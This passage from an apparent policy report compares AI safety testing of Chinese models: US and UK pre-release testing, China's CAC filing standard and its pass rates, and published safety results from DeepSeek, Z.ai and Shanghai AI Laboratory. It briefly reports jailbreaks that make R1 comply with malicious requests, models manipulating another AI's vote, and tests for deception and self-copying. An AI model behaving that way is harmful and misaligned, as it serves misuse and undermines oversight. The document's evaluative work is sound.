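There is no sign that the results led Moonshot to do either, and it released the weights on schedule. UK AISI and CAISI had found the model well behind the leading American ones, so Moonshot could reasonably have decided that their results were no reason to wait. A finding that Kimi K3 matched Mythos would have been a much harder test of Moonshot's willingness to delay.

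Testers also had only seven working days between the launch on Thursday 16 July and the deadline on Monday 27 July, about a third of the 20 that the EU's code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. They could not retrain the model to remove its refusals, so they could find a dangerous ability but not rule one out.

Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 was less helpful to outsiders. If the company had put the model online during the roughly two weeks between announcing and releasing it, foreign institutes could have started testing it without delaying the release.

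Even so, a public launch is a poor substitute for the preview that OpenAI gave its partners, because attackers get access to the model at the same time as defenders. The developer can at least monitor and ban accounts while it holds the only copy of the model.

China's draft export controls could discourage developers from offering hosted access to a model before releasing its weights. If the model reached a global top ten while it was online, the developer would need a licence to release the weights.

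### The limits of early testing in the United States

The American testing that Chinese models miss is a fairly limited check. Developers take part voluntarily, and Trump specified in his June order that the framework did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. NIST credits CAISI's agreements with "voluntary product improvements" and doesn't mention any release that the results blocked. GPT-5.6 reached the public after a delay of only weeks.

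The GPT-5.6 case complicates this a little, since OpenAI reportedly waited for the Commerce Department's approval before releasing the model. A government request can be hard to refuse, especially for a company that wants to keep good relations with the government. But a delay that depends on those relations protects the public less than a rule would.

Outsiders can't judge the new framework well either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised it in August without publishing it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers, using a classified test of cyber ability. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the process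 can catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards independently.

CAISI's position is insecure. In May it still had no permanent basis in law, and the administration had recently forced out a director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, which raised concerns about their independence.

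UK AISI has even less control over its access, although it is one of the world's best-funded testing institutes and the US is an ally. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release but didn't receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration withdrew the request some weeks later, in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

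These weaknesses make early testing less valuable than the agreements suggest, but it is still useful. The US government learned about GPT-5.6's abilities while OpenAI could still restrict who used the model, whereas it could test GLM-5.2 only once criminals could download it too.

### Why a Chinese developer might refuse

A Chinese company that joined the American framework would be submitting an unreleased model for testing in which the NSA, an intelligence agency, plays a leading part. The NSA could learn how far the company had progressed and look for weaknesses in a product that Chinese businesses and officials might soon use. The company would also have to trust that nothing leaked to its American competitors. Trump's order includes promises of confidentiality and intellectual property protection, but the company would have little chance of enforcing them against the US government.

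The American government's treatment of Britain shows that states take such concerns seriously even with an ally. A US official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing new models with partners. Beijing could likewise insist on securing Chinese systems before sharing models with a rival.

American law could also limit early testing, which is most useful when the testers tell the developer exactly what to fix. Z.ai is on the US Entity List, so giving it detailed feedback about an unpublished weakness might require an export licence. This is a smaller problem for developers that aren't on the list.

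But a Chinese developer would benefit from early testing. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, foreign customers had no independent evidence for its claims about the model, and a good result from a respected institute would have made those claims more convincing. A developer could offer access through a private API. This would protect its technology better than handing over the weights, and would avoid the licence that China's draft controls would require for a transfer. An institute in a third country might also be easier to accept than CAISI.

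CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't mention any access before the public launch. CAISI and the developers may have arranged access privately, since neither side would have much reason to advertise it. The nearest known precedent is commercial. Together AI and Modal reportedly offered Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, so Moonshot may have given them the weights early. If it did, it trusted American businesses with unreleased weights when it had a commercial reason to.

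## China's mandatory security assessments as evidence

American developers can choose whether to let the government test a model before release, but a Chinese company must assess a chatbot and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before offering it to the public in China. More than a thousand services, including DeepSeek's, have completed this process, so a foreign tester might hope to learn something about a Chinese model from its official approval.

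The company's "security assessments" deal mostly with what a model writes. The name is slightly misleading in English because the Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security.

### How a company gets approval

The security assessment requirement comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this includes even ordinary chatbots and image generators, whether people use them on a website or through an API.

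The Interim Measures don't explain the procedure in detail. A fuller account comes from Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in ChinaTalk whose pseudonymous author interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another and said that the procedure kept changing, so some details may be out of date. A company typically goes through these steps:

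1. It registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. It assesses the service itself or hires an outside firm to do so.
3. It submits its assessment report, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
4. It gives the provincial cyberspace office accounts for testing the model before launch. If officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
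5. The provincial office forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*.
6. The service appears on a public list.

An app that only sends requests to another company's filed model doesn't need a full filing of its own and only has to register with the local authorities. By the end of October 2026, China had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). There had been 748 filed services at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Neither total is a count of China's models or developers, because one company can file several services.

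Regulators enforce the duty. Under the Interim Measures, they can order a company to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The first phase of the CAC's 2025 national campaign against AI misuse targeted unfiled models, among other things. By June, platforms in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

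### Services and releases outside the duty

Article 2 excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally to write code without filing anything. A bank's internal assistant would normally be exempt too, although people in the industry told Bit Wise that regulators interpreted "public" fairly broadly and might include some products meant only for businesses.

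The exclusion also covers services that Chinese companies offer only abroad. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while waiting for approval at home.

The Interim Measures regulate services and don't mention model weights. A developer that uploads weights to Hugging Face is giving people files to run themselves, so on a plain reading the upload alone needs no assessment, though neither the Interim Measures nor the technical standard settles this. An assessment is required when somebody in China uses those weights to run a public service. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina, says that a company will probably need a full filing if it deploys an open-source model independently or changes a model's weights.

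Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government has the legal or other means to stop a release, and concludes that officials did not consider the risks of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Outsiders can learn something about the government's priorities from this, but very little about the models, because officials have not published any test results behind those decisions.

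Most of these developers also run chatbots in China, so some version of their models should go through the filing process, though it may not be the version that foreigners download. After an important update, the technical standard calls for a new in-house assessment but not a new test by officials. Article 17 requires companies to report changes to their filings, but it doesn't specify how large a change has to be before officials look at the model again. A chatbot's entry from a 2024 filing is therefore poor evidence that officials have tested the much stronger model it uses now.

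### What the standard tests

A technical standard gives companies the details of the assessment. TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards, released the first version, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February 2024. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China and took effect on 1 November 2025.

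The "T" marks it as a recommended standard. But the agencies intend it to support filing and testing, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting approval. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The company has to write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks, and update it at least once a month.

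| Group | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 50 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | Copyright infringement, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy |
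| Failings in sensitive services such as medicine | 2 | 20 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers |

The company also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a model therefore has to answer many political questions in a way the assessors find acceptable, rather than refusing to discuss politics.

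The company then draws random samples from the banks and checks the model's responses:

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| People check answers for the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% contain none of them |
| Software checks answers for the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% contain none of them |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
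| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | It refuses no more than 5% |

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. Reviewers find a listed risk in 70 of 1,000 answers, and software flags 90 of 1,000, so the pass rates are 93% and 91%. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%. All three results are high enough. But the chatbot also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 7%, and the limit is 5%. It fails this part of the assessment because it has to meet every requirement.

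The company retrains the model to refuse less. The model now refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but reviewers find risks in 115 of 1,000 answers. The pass rate has dropped to 88.5%, so the model fails again. The company has to keep adjusting the model until it meets all four requirements at once.

These limits apply to the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a company that follows the standard can't rely on an output filter to reach 90%. It has to train acceptable answers into the model, which matters to anyone who downloads the weights.

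The standard also covers training data. A company must reject a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes most of the 31 risks. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, regulators can ask a company to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. Chinese officials can therefore demand some of the information that foreign testers lack when they test downloaded weights.

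### How much a pass rate means

A 90% pass rate is an average over very different risks, so a model can reach it while failing completely on one of them. If only 20 questions in a bank of 2,000 cover invasion of privacy, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. A model could answer all ten badly and lose only one percentage point.

Companies also choose much of the mix of questions. The minimums cover only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and a company can divide the other 870 as it likes, so the share on core values could range from 20% to about 64%. If DeepSeek scored 92% and Alibaba scored 95%, nobody could tell from those scores which model was safer.

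A bigger problem is that companies may train their models on the test questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but doesn't require separate questions for training and the final assessment. The monthly updates help a little. The questions officials bring themselves in the fourth step would help much more, but nobody has published them.

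The standard doesn't require any of the questions to include a jailbreak either. Companies must monitor user input for malicious attacks, but the standard doesn't set a proportion of attacks that must fail. DeepSeek's record suggests how much this can matter. Its service was on the list by 31 March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Six months later, CAISI reported that a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's R1-0528 to comply with nearly all malicious requests. The comparison isn't exact, because CAISI tested downloaded weights and the filing covers a service with filters, but it shows that a developer can get a service approved in China and also publish a model that is very easy to misuse.

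### Weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control

None of the 31 risks specifically concerns help with weapons or malware, or AI systems that escape human control. A company could include a question about making a nerve agent under terrorism, national security or harm to health, but it could also fill all three categories with questions about slogans and medical advice and still follow the standard.

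In the earlier version, from 2024, TC260 did tell companies to pay close attention to AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI for writing malware or creating biological and chemical weapons. It set no test questions or pass rate for these dangers. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China left the instruction out of the 2025 standard.

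The 2025 version is stricter in some other ways. The question banks must now cover every language the service supports, as well as images, audio and video if it produces them. Companies must also check their models regularly for backdoors and record what they find. Those records would interest American officials, who worry about backdoors in Chinese models, but the standard doesn't specify how thorough the checks must be or require companies to publish the records.

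China addressed the most serious risks in a separate document, version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 released in September 2025, five months after the government issued the standard. The framework discusses loss of human control, the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the risks of open-source models. This shows that Chinese regulators know about the dangers that CAISI and UK AISI test for. But the framework is guidance, with no equivalent of the 2,000 questions or the 90% threshold, so a company can't pass or fail it.

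Other changes in 2025 had a similarly indirect effect. In August the government proposed ethics rules that would require expert review of certain research, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems. In September TC260 published a guide to handling incidents. According to Mondaq, it tells companies to notify the authorities immediately of a serious incident, such as a grave violation of core values or a large data leak, if it happens five times within 24 hours or affects more than 10,000 users. In October China amended its Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI that emphasises ethics and risk monitoring.

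The changes in 2026 have mostly extended the rules to new kinds of product. China introduced measures for AI services that imitate human interaction, and the CAC began listing models that run on phones. The 2025 standard requires these models to include an on-device keyword filter.

### What outsiders can see

The public list gives the model's name, the company that filed it, its location and a registration number, according to DataGuidance's *China*. It does not include scores, test questions or the assessment report.

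For example, Apple filed Apple Intelligence on 8 July 2026 for use on its phones, according to IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). The registration number begins with "Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng", followed by digits that appear to include a date, 16 June 2025. If Apple applied on that date, approval took almost 13 months. An outsider can't tell whether officials spent that time testing the model, Apple had to change it repeatedly, or the delay had nothing to do with safety.

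The government doesn't publish failures. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. Counting the models that haven't completed the process doesn't help much in estimating failures. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed it, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have applied.

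A listed service may not have met every requirement. Under the 2024 version, a company could report partial compliance, explain what it had done so far and set out a plan for the rest. Three responsible people at the company had to sign the report, which gave them a personal reason to take it seriously. Nobody outside the process knows how often the CAC has accepted partial compliance.

It is also unclear who does the government's testing. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had hired outside agencies, but the article does not name any. Others disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or just forwarded documents. Everyone interviewed agreed that officials would focus on the content of the models' answers.

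The number of applications may also limit how carefully officials can test. One lawyer said in 2024, when the list had fewer than 200 entries, that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting thorough checks to high-risk models. In September and October 2026, the CAC added 133 services, or more than two a day. Officials may have hired more testers or automated the work since 2024. If they haven't, few services can have been tested for close to the 22 days CAISI took to test GLM-5.2.

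Foreign institutes can't easily get the results from officials or outside assessors, because Article 19 bars both from disclosing the trade secrets they learn in the process. The article doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own assessment, which would make the approval much more useful as evidence. A report with the questions, the score for each risk and the exact model version would let outsiders repeat the test on the weights.

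### An outside check on political content

The censorship tests of downloaded models partly check what the rules achieve. The party narratives and false answers that testers found in these models came from the weights, not from a company's filters. Webster likewise writes that Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline" built into their weights, as one would expect from a standard that tests a model's direct output.

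The limit on refusals may help explain the false answers. A model that refuses too many questions about Chinese history will fail the assessment, so its developer has a reason to teach it acceptable answers instead. This explanation would fit Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which clearly refused very few sensitive prompts. It fits R1 less well, since R1 often refused.

The rules probably aren't the only cause, since a model can also pick up official narratives from Chinese websites without any deliberate training. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released five days after the 2025 standard took effect, repeated far fewer party narratives in English than in Chinese, even though the standard requires tests in every language a service supports. Moonshot may have paid less attention to English, or the English answers may have been neutral enough to pass the tests.

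For a foreign buyer, the approval of a Chinese chatbot is therefore reasonable evidence that it will avoid openly challenging the government in Chinese. Approval is very weak evidence of whether the model would help with a cyber attack, because the assessment may not have tested for that.

### Stricter control than in the United States?

Scholars disagree about how strict the filing system is. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their assessments with a local office and didn't need a licence. Matt Sheehan found that regulators treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The interviews in Bit Wise mostly support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots in 2024. Zhang's description better fits the registration of algorithms, which is easier.

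If Sheehan is right, China's CAC, unlike the US government, can keep a chatbot offline until the company changes it, even if the company doesn't want to cooperate. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 was at least formally voluntary.

Critics of this comparison can reply that the CAC uses its power mainly to control content. Of the 1,130 questions that the standard reserves for particular risks, 850 concern core values or discrimination. The Chinese system covers far more products than CAISI does but apparently tests much less for the dangers that worry foreign governments most. Its content control also goes beyond political censorship. Many of the rules protect users from discrimination, defamation or bad medical advice, and American developers face no comparable federal test for these before release.

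China's control is also weakest where foreign testers most need help. A company must get approval before offering even a modest chatbot to the public in China, but apparently needs no approval under these rules to publish the weights of a model that can attack corporate networks. The draft export controls could change this for the largest models, but probably won't if MOFCOM automatically grants licences for open releases.

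The filing system could become a serious check on dangerous abilities without a new law. Officials already have access to models before launch, and the government could add weapons and cyber attacks to the list of risks, with their own minimum number of questions and pass rate. The 2025 standard moved away from this, but the Governance Framework and President Xi's call in July 2026 for better protection against loss of control suggest that the next revision might not do the same.

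## Tests by Chinese developers and institutes

Chinese regulators don't publish the results of their assessments, so outsiders have to rely on what Chinese developers and research institutes choose to release. Most developers release little about safety, but DeepSeek attached a long safety report to its paper on R1, and Z.ai has begun to publish detailed results from tests of cyber ability. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, test models from many companies, including American ones.

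### DeepSeek's safety report on R1

*Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's paper on how it trained the model, in September 2025. The attached safety report gives results for R1 with and without the filter on DeepSeek's own service. The report is especially useful to people who download the weights, because the filter doesn't come with them.

The filter first compares each question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with a prompt that lists 11 safety standards. These cover subjects such as cybercrime and medical advice, as well as compliance with "local policies". V3's verdict determines whether the service retracts the answer. A dangerous question with none of the keywords would apparently not reach V3.

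DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its grades matched those of human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 17.6% | 8.1% |
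| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% |

DeepSeek's own service was therefore about as safe as o1, while the downloaded version of R1 was the least safe model in the table. DeepSeek claims in its commentary that R1 handles questions about illegal activity exceptionally well. This is true only with the filter, which cut unsafe answers in that category from 28.9%, the highest of any model, to 6.6%.

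DeepSeek also used HarmBench, the source of Cisco's 50 requests. R1 responded safely to 89.3% of requests with the filter and 35.0% without it, compared with 84.0% for o1. DeepSeek blames much of the poor result on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which most people would consider a minor failing. But Cisco found R1 much easier to jailbreak than o1. DeepSeek tested jailbreaks separately and reported that its filter was particularly helpful against them.

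In another test, DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages. R1 scored 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o and 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A refusal earned four points out of five, so a filter could raise the score considerably just by blocking more questions.

Outside tests broadly agree with DeepSeek's own results for the unfiltered model. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 gave more unsafe responses than GPT-4o and ten times as many as OpenAI's o3-mini. Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who mostly work at Chinese institutions, tested DeepSeek's models in Chinese and English and found "significant safety vulnerabilities". Criticism of DeepSeek's safety therefore doesn't come only from American competitors and officials.

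Anyone can repeat the public benchmarks on R1's weights. DeepSeek also published the prompt it gives V3, so outsiders can rebuild part of the filter. The main test uses 1,120 questions that DeepSeek describes as an internal dataset, so outsiders can't repeat it. Almost all of the safety report is about R1's answers to users, and it includes no test of agent hijacking or of how far R1 could carry out a cyber attack by itself.

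### What Z.ai published about GLM-5.3

In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results for cyber ability, agent security (mainly resistance to hijacking) or safeguards. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, the page that accompanies the weights, includes results for cyber ability but still none for agent security or safeguards. Selected security partners took part in Z.ai's safety evaluation before the weights came out, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but the model card doesn't include the results.

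Z.ai reports its cyber tests in much more detail, giving its settings and time limits and describing how it tried to prevent cheating, for instance by blocking most websites. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%. Z.ai ran the 1,507 tasks only once, and GLM-5.3's lead of less than one percentage point could easily be chance. All eight models in Z.ai's table scored between 77% and 85%, so CyberGym is not a good way to tell them apart.

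ExploitBench separates the models better. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.0% and 76.5%. Z.ai also lists scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, two older models, which almost exactly match the 24% and 32% that UK AISI and CAISI published in July. Z.ai may have taken the other models' scores from published results, because its model card describes only how it tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. If Z.ai measured both older models itself, the match would strongly confirm the July figures.

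Z.ai's claims about real software are easier to check. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company published a record of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers can confirm whether the flaws exist, so this record is better evidence than a benchmark score that only Z.ai has measured.

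The most worrying fact on the model card may be that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributes all the improvement to post-training, the later stage where a developer teaches a model particular skills and behaviour. The company more than doubled the ExploitBench score this way. Since GLM-5.2's weights were public, another group with enough expertise, data and computing power might have done something similar. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only as Z.ai had released it, so its results don't show what such a group could have turned the model into.

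Concordia AI and Z.ai jointly wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) and published it in November. The framework recommends that developers test for this problem by retraining a model in the ways an attacker might and measuring its most dangerous abilities before deciding whether to publish the weights. A developer would release a "green" model in full, restrict or stage the release of a "yellow" one, and suspend the release of a "red" one.

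GLM-5.3's model card has no results from such retraining. Z.ai released the model before the framework came out, so its next major release will be a fairer test of whether it follows its own advice. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged release, saying that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their source is Z.ai's statement of 14 August, made before the evaluations were finished.

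Even so, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, published the first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) in July 2025. It covered seven kinds of risk, and Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests. Version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published under the same title in February 2026, updated only the tests for the other five risks: cyber attacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, and models that copy themselves to other machines.

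The laboratory chose eight Chinese and five American models. Two of the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-max and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8, are closed, and Western government institutes have published little on models of this kind.

For the cyber test, Liu and colleagues used 32 simulated environments. Seventeen contain a single known flaw. Seven have several machines, usually including some secure ones, so the model has to work out which to attack. Five require it to break into one machine and use that to reach another, and three have a firewall in front of the target. Each model had five attempts at every task. Its overall score is

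0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D,

where A, B, C and D are its scores from 0 to 1 on the four groups, in the order above. In one of the persuasion tests, each model tried to manipulate how another AI model voted.

| Model | Country | Weights | Cyber score | Successful vote manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | Closed | 0.335 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | US | Closed | 0.280 | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-max | China | Closed | 0.190 | 87.5% |
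| Doubao Seed 1.8 | China | Closed | 0.170 | 94.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | Open | 0.166 | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | Closed | 0.161 | 92.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | China | Open | 0.153 | 68.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | China | Open | 0.075 | 91.7% |
| Kimi K2 | China | Open | 0.063 | 71.4% |
| Grok 4 | US | Closed | 0.012 | 79.2% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did best on the cyber test, as they do in CAISI's reports. The Chinese government backs the institute that ran the test, so this agreement makes CAISI's results harder to dismiss as American propaganda. But Qwen3-max scored higher than Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, so the test doesn't show that American models in general are better at hacking.

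Some of the cyber scores conflict with the paper's text. Liu and colleagues write that no model completed any of the firewall tasks, but their table gives Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 a third of the available points. Without those points, GPT-5.2's total score would fall to about 0.21, not far above Qwen3-max's 0.19. Partial credit might explain the firewall points, although the published formula counts every task as either a success or a failure. Liu and colleagues also call Seed-OSS-36B the worst performer, but Kimi K2 and Grok 4 scored lower. Claude would still come first after any correction, but the smaller differences between models aren't reliable.

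The persuasion results are even harder to interpret. In a second test, which measured whether a model could change another model's opinion, every model succeeded in at least 82% of cases and two in 99%, but the target model may have been easy to persuade. Neither test shows how well the models would persuade people, which the laboratory examined in its first edition.

Outsiders could repeat much of the cyber test on the open-weight models. The laboratory took some of its environments from Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable software, and published its scoring formula and step limits. But it published only part of the instructions it gave the models, and different instructions could change the scores.

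The laboratory is backed by the government and builds its own models, which are reasons for caution. But it doesn't belong to any of the companies it tested, and it published results unflattering to Chinese ones. ByteDance's Doubao, for example, was the most successful at manipulating votes.

In *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, Concordia AI introduced a platform for tracking risks over time in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, and its first report was for the third quarter of 2025. Concordia argued that developers' assessments of their own models lack common standards and independent checks, and that occasional outside tests don't show trends.

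Concordia calls itself an independent social enterprise, but its work with Z.ai complicates that claim. Three of the eight contributors to their joint framework are from Z.ai. Working with a developer can give a tester better information and doesn't prove bias, but it means somebody else should check any favourable results Concordia publishes about Z.ai's models.

### How Chinese testers reach American models

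OpenAI doesn't offer its services in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from there. Anthropic doesn't serve China either. In September 2025 it extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese companies, so a Chinese firm can no longer open an account through a Singapore subsidiary under Anthropic's terms.

These blocks do not always prevent testing. DeepSeek used OpenAI's published figures to compare R1's abilities with o1's, explaining that the o1 API was "challenging" to access from mainland China. But its safety report includes o1's results on DeepSeek's internal questions. OpenAI could not have published those results, so DeepSeek must have found some way to put the questions to o1.

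Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released a few weeks after tightening its rules. The laboratory finished testing GPT-5.2 within two months of its release. In describing the models it tested, the laboratory doesn't say how it got access to them. It might have used a cloud company or a partner abroad, or had permission.

Informal access is a poor basis for a long cyber test because the tester would look like a hacker to the provider and could easily lose the account. Liu and colleagues' 32 tasks would take about 18,000 steps if a model used every attempt and step they allowed, and most of those steps would be part of an attack.

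If the laboratory had only ordinary accounts, filters may also have lowered the American models' scores on its cyber tests. CAISI avoids this problem through its arrangements with developers. Grok 4 completed only one of the 17 simplest tasks, which could be due to refusals or a technical fault more than a lack of ability.

Chinese testers have even less access to the strongest American cyber models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, and a Chinese institute would be unlikely to qualify. Z.ai also limited early access to GLM-5.3 to selected partners, but it then published the weights, so American testers can now run and retrain the model on their own machines. Chinese testers have no comparable way to examine Anthropic's Mythos 5, even though Chinese companies and hospitals may need to defend themselves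 against attackers who use a similar model.

Business decisions partly explain this imbalance. Chinese testers can download American open-weight models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's list includes Google's Gemma 3. American testers can't download Alibaba's Qwen3-max, which is closed. But the best American models are all closed, and regional blocks add a second barrier. A researcher in London can open an account on Alibaba's international site, while a researcher in Beijing can't legitimately open one with OpenAI.

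### The dispute over training on American models' answers

American companies have a commercial reason to deny Chinese developers access to their models. A competitor can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this.

Similar accusations followed the strongest Chinese releases of 2026. In June, researchers at the US company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. In July, some AI experts were sceptical of the White House's claim that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Semafor. Several leading Chinese companies denied the broader accusation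 that US security agencies made in September.

DeepSeek gave a more specific reply while *Nature* was reviewing its paper. It said that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data might include text those models had generated. Such text could plausibly explain some similarities between Chinese and American models, which makes distillation hard to prove from a model's answers alone. The American companies' account records would be better evidence because they could show who had collected answers in bulk, though not what the customer did with them.

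Distillation can also be hard to distinguish from safety research. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o add reasoning to 9,566 records of human behaviour, then trained two of Alibaba's older Qwen models on the results to make them harder to manipulate. The smaller model's average change of opinion under persuasion fell by 62%. They did this openly and for a good purpose, but they still trained Chinese models on an American model's output.

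Counting requests would not help a company tell testing from copying. The laboratory's training set had only about half as many answers as one model could produce in its full cyber test. A modest number of answers can therefore teach a small model a narrow skill, though copying the general ability of a leading model would probably take far more.

OpenAI or Anthropic could reduce the risk by giving a Chinese institute an account limited to an agreed set of tests and a fixed number of questions. A limit of 1,120 questions would be enough to repeat DeepSeek's main safety test but of little use to a company trying to copy a frontier model. The companies would still have good reason to refuse requests for working cyber attacks, since the answers could be dangerous, but less reason to refuse tests of political bias or agent hijacking.

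## Legal powers and agreements that give testers access

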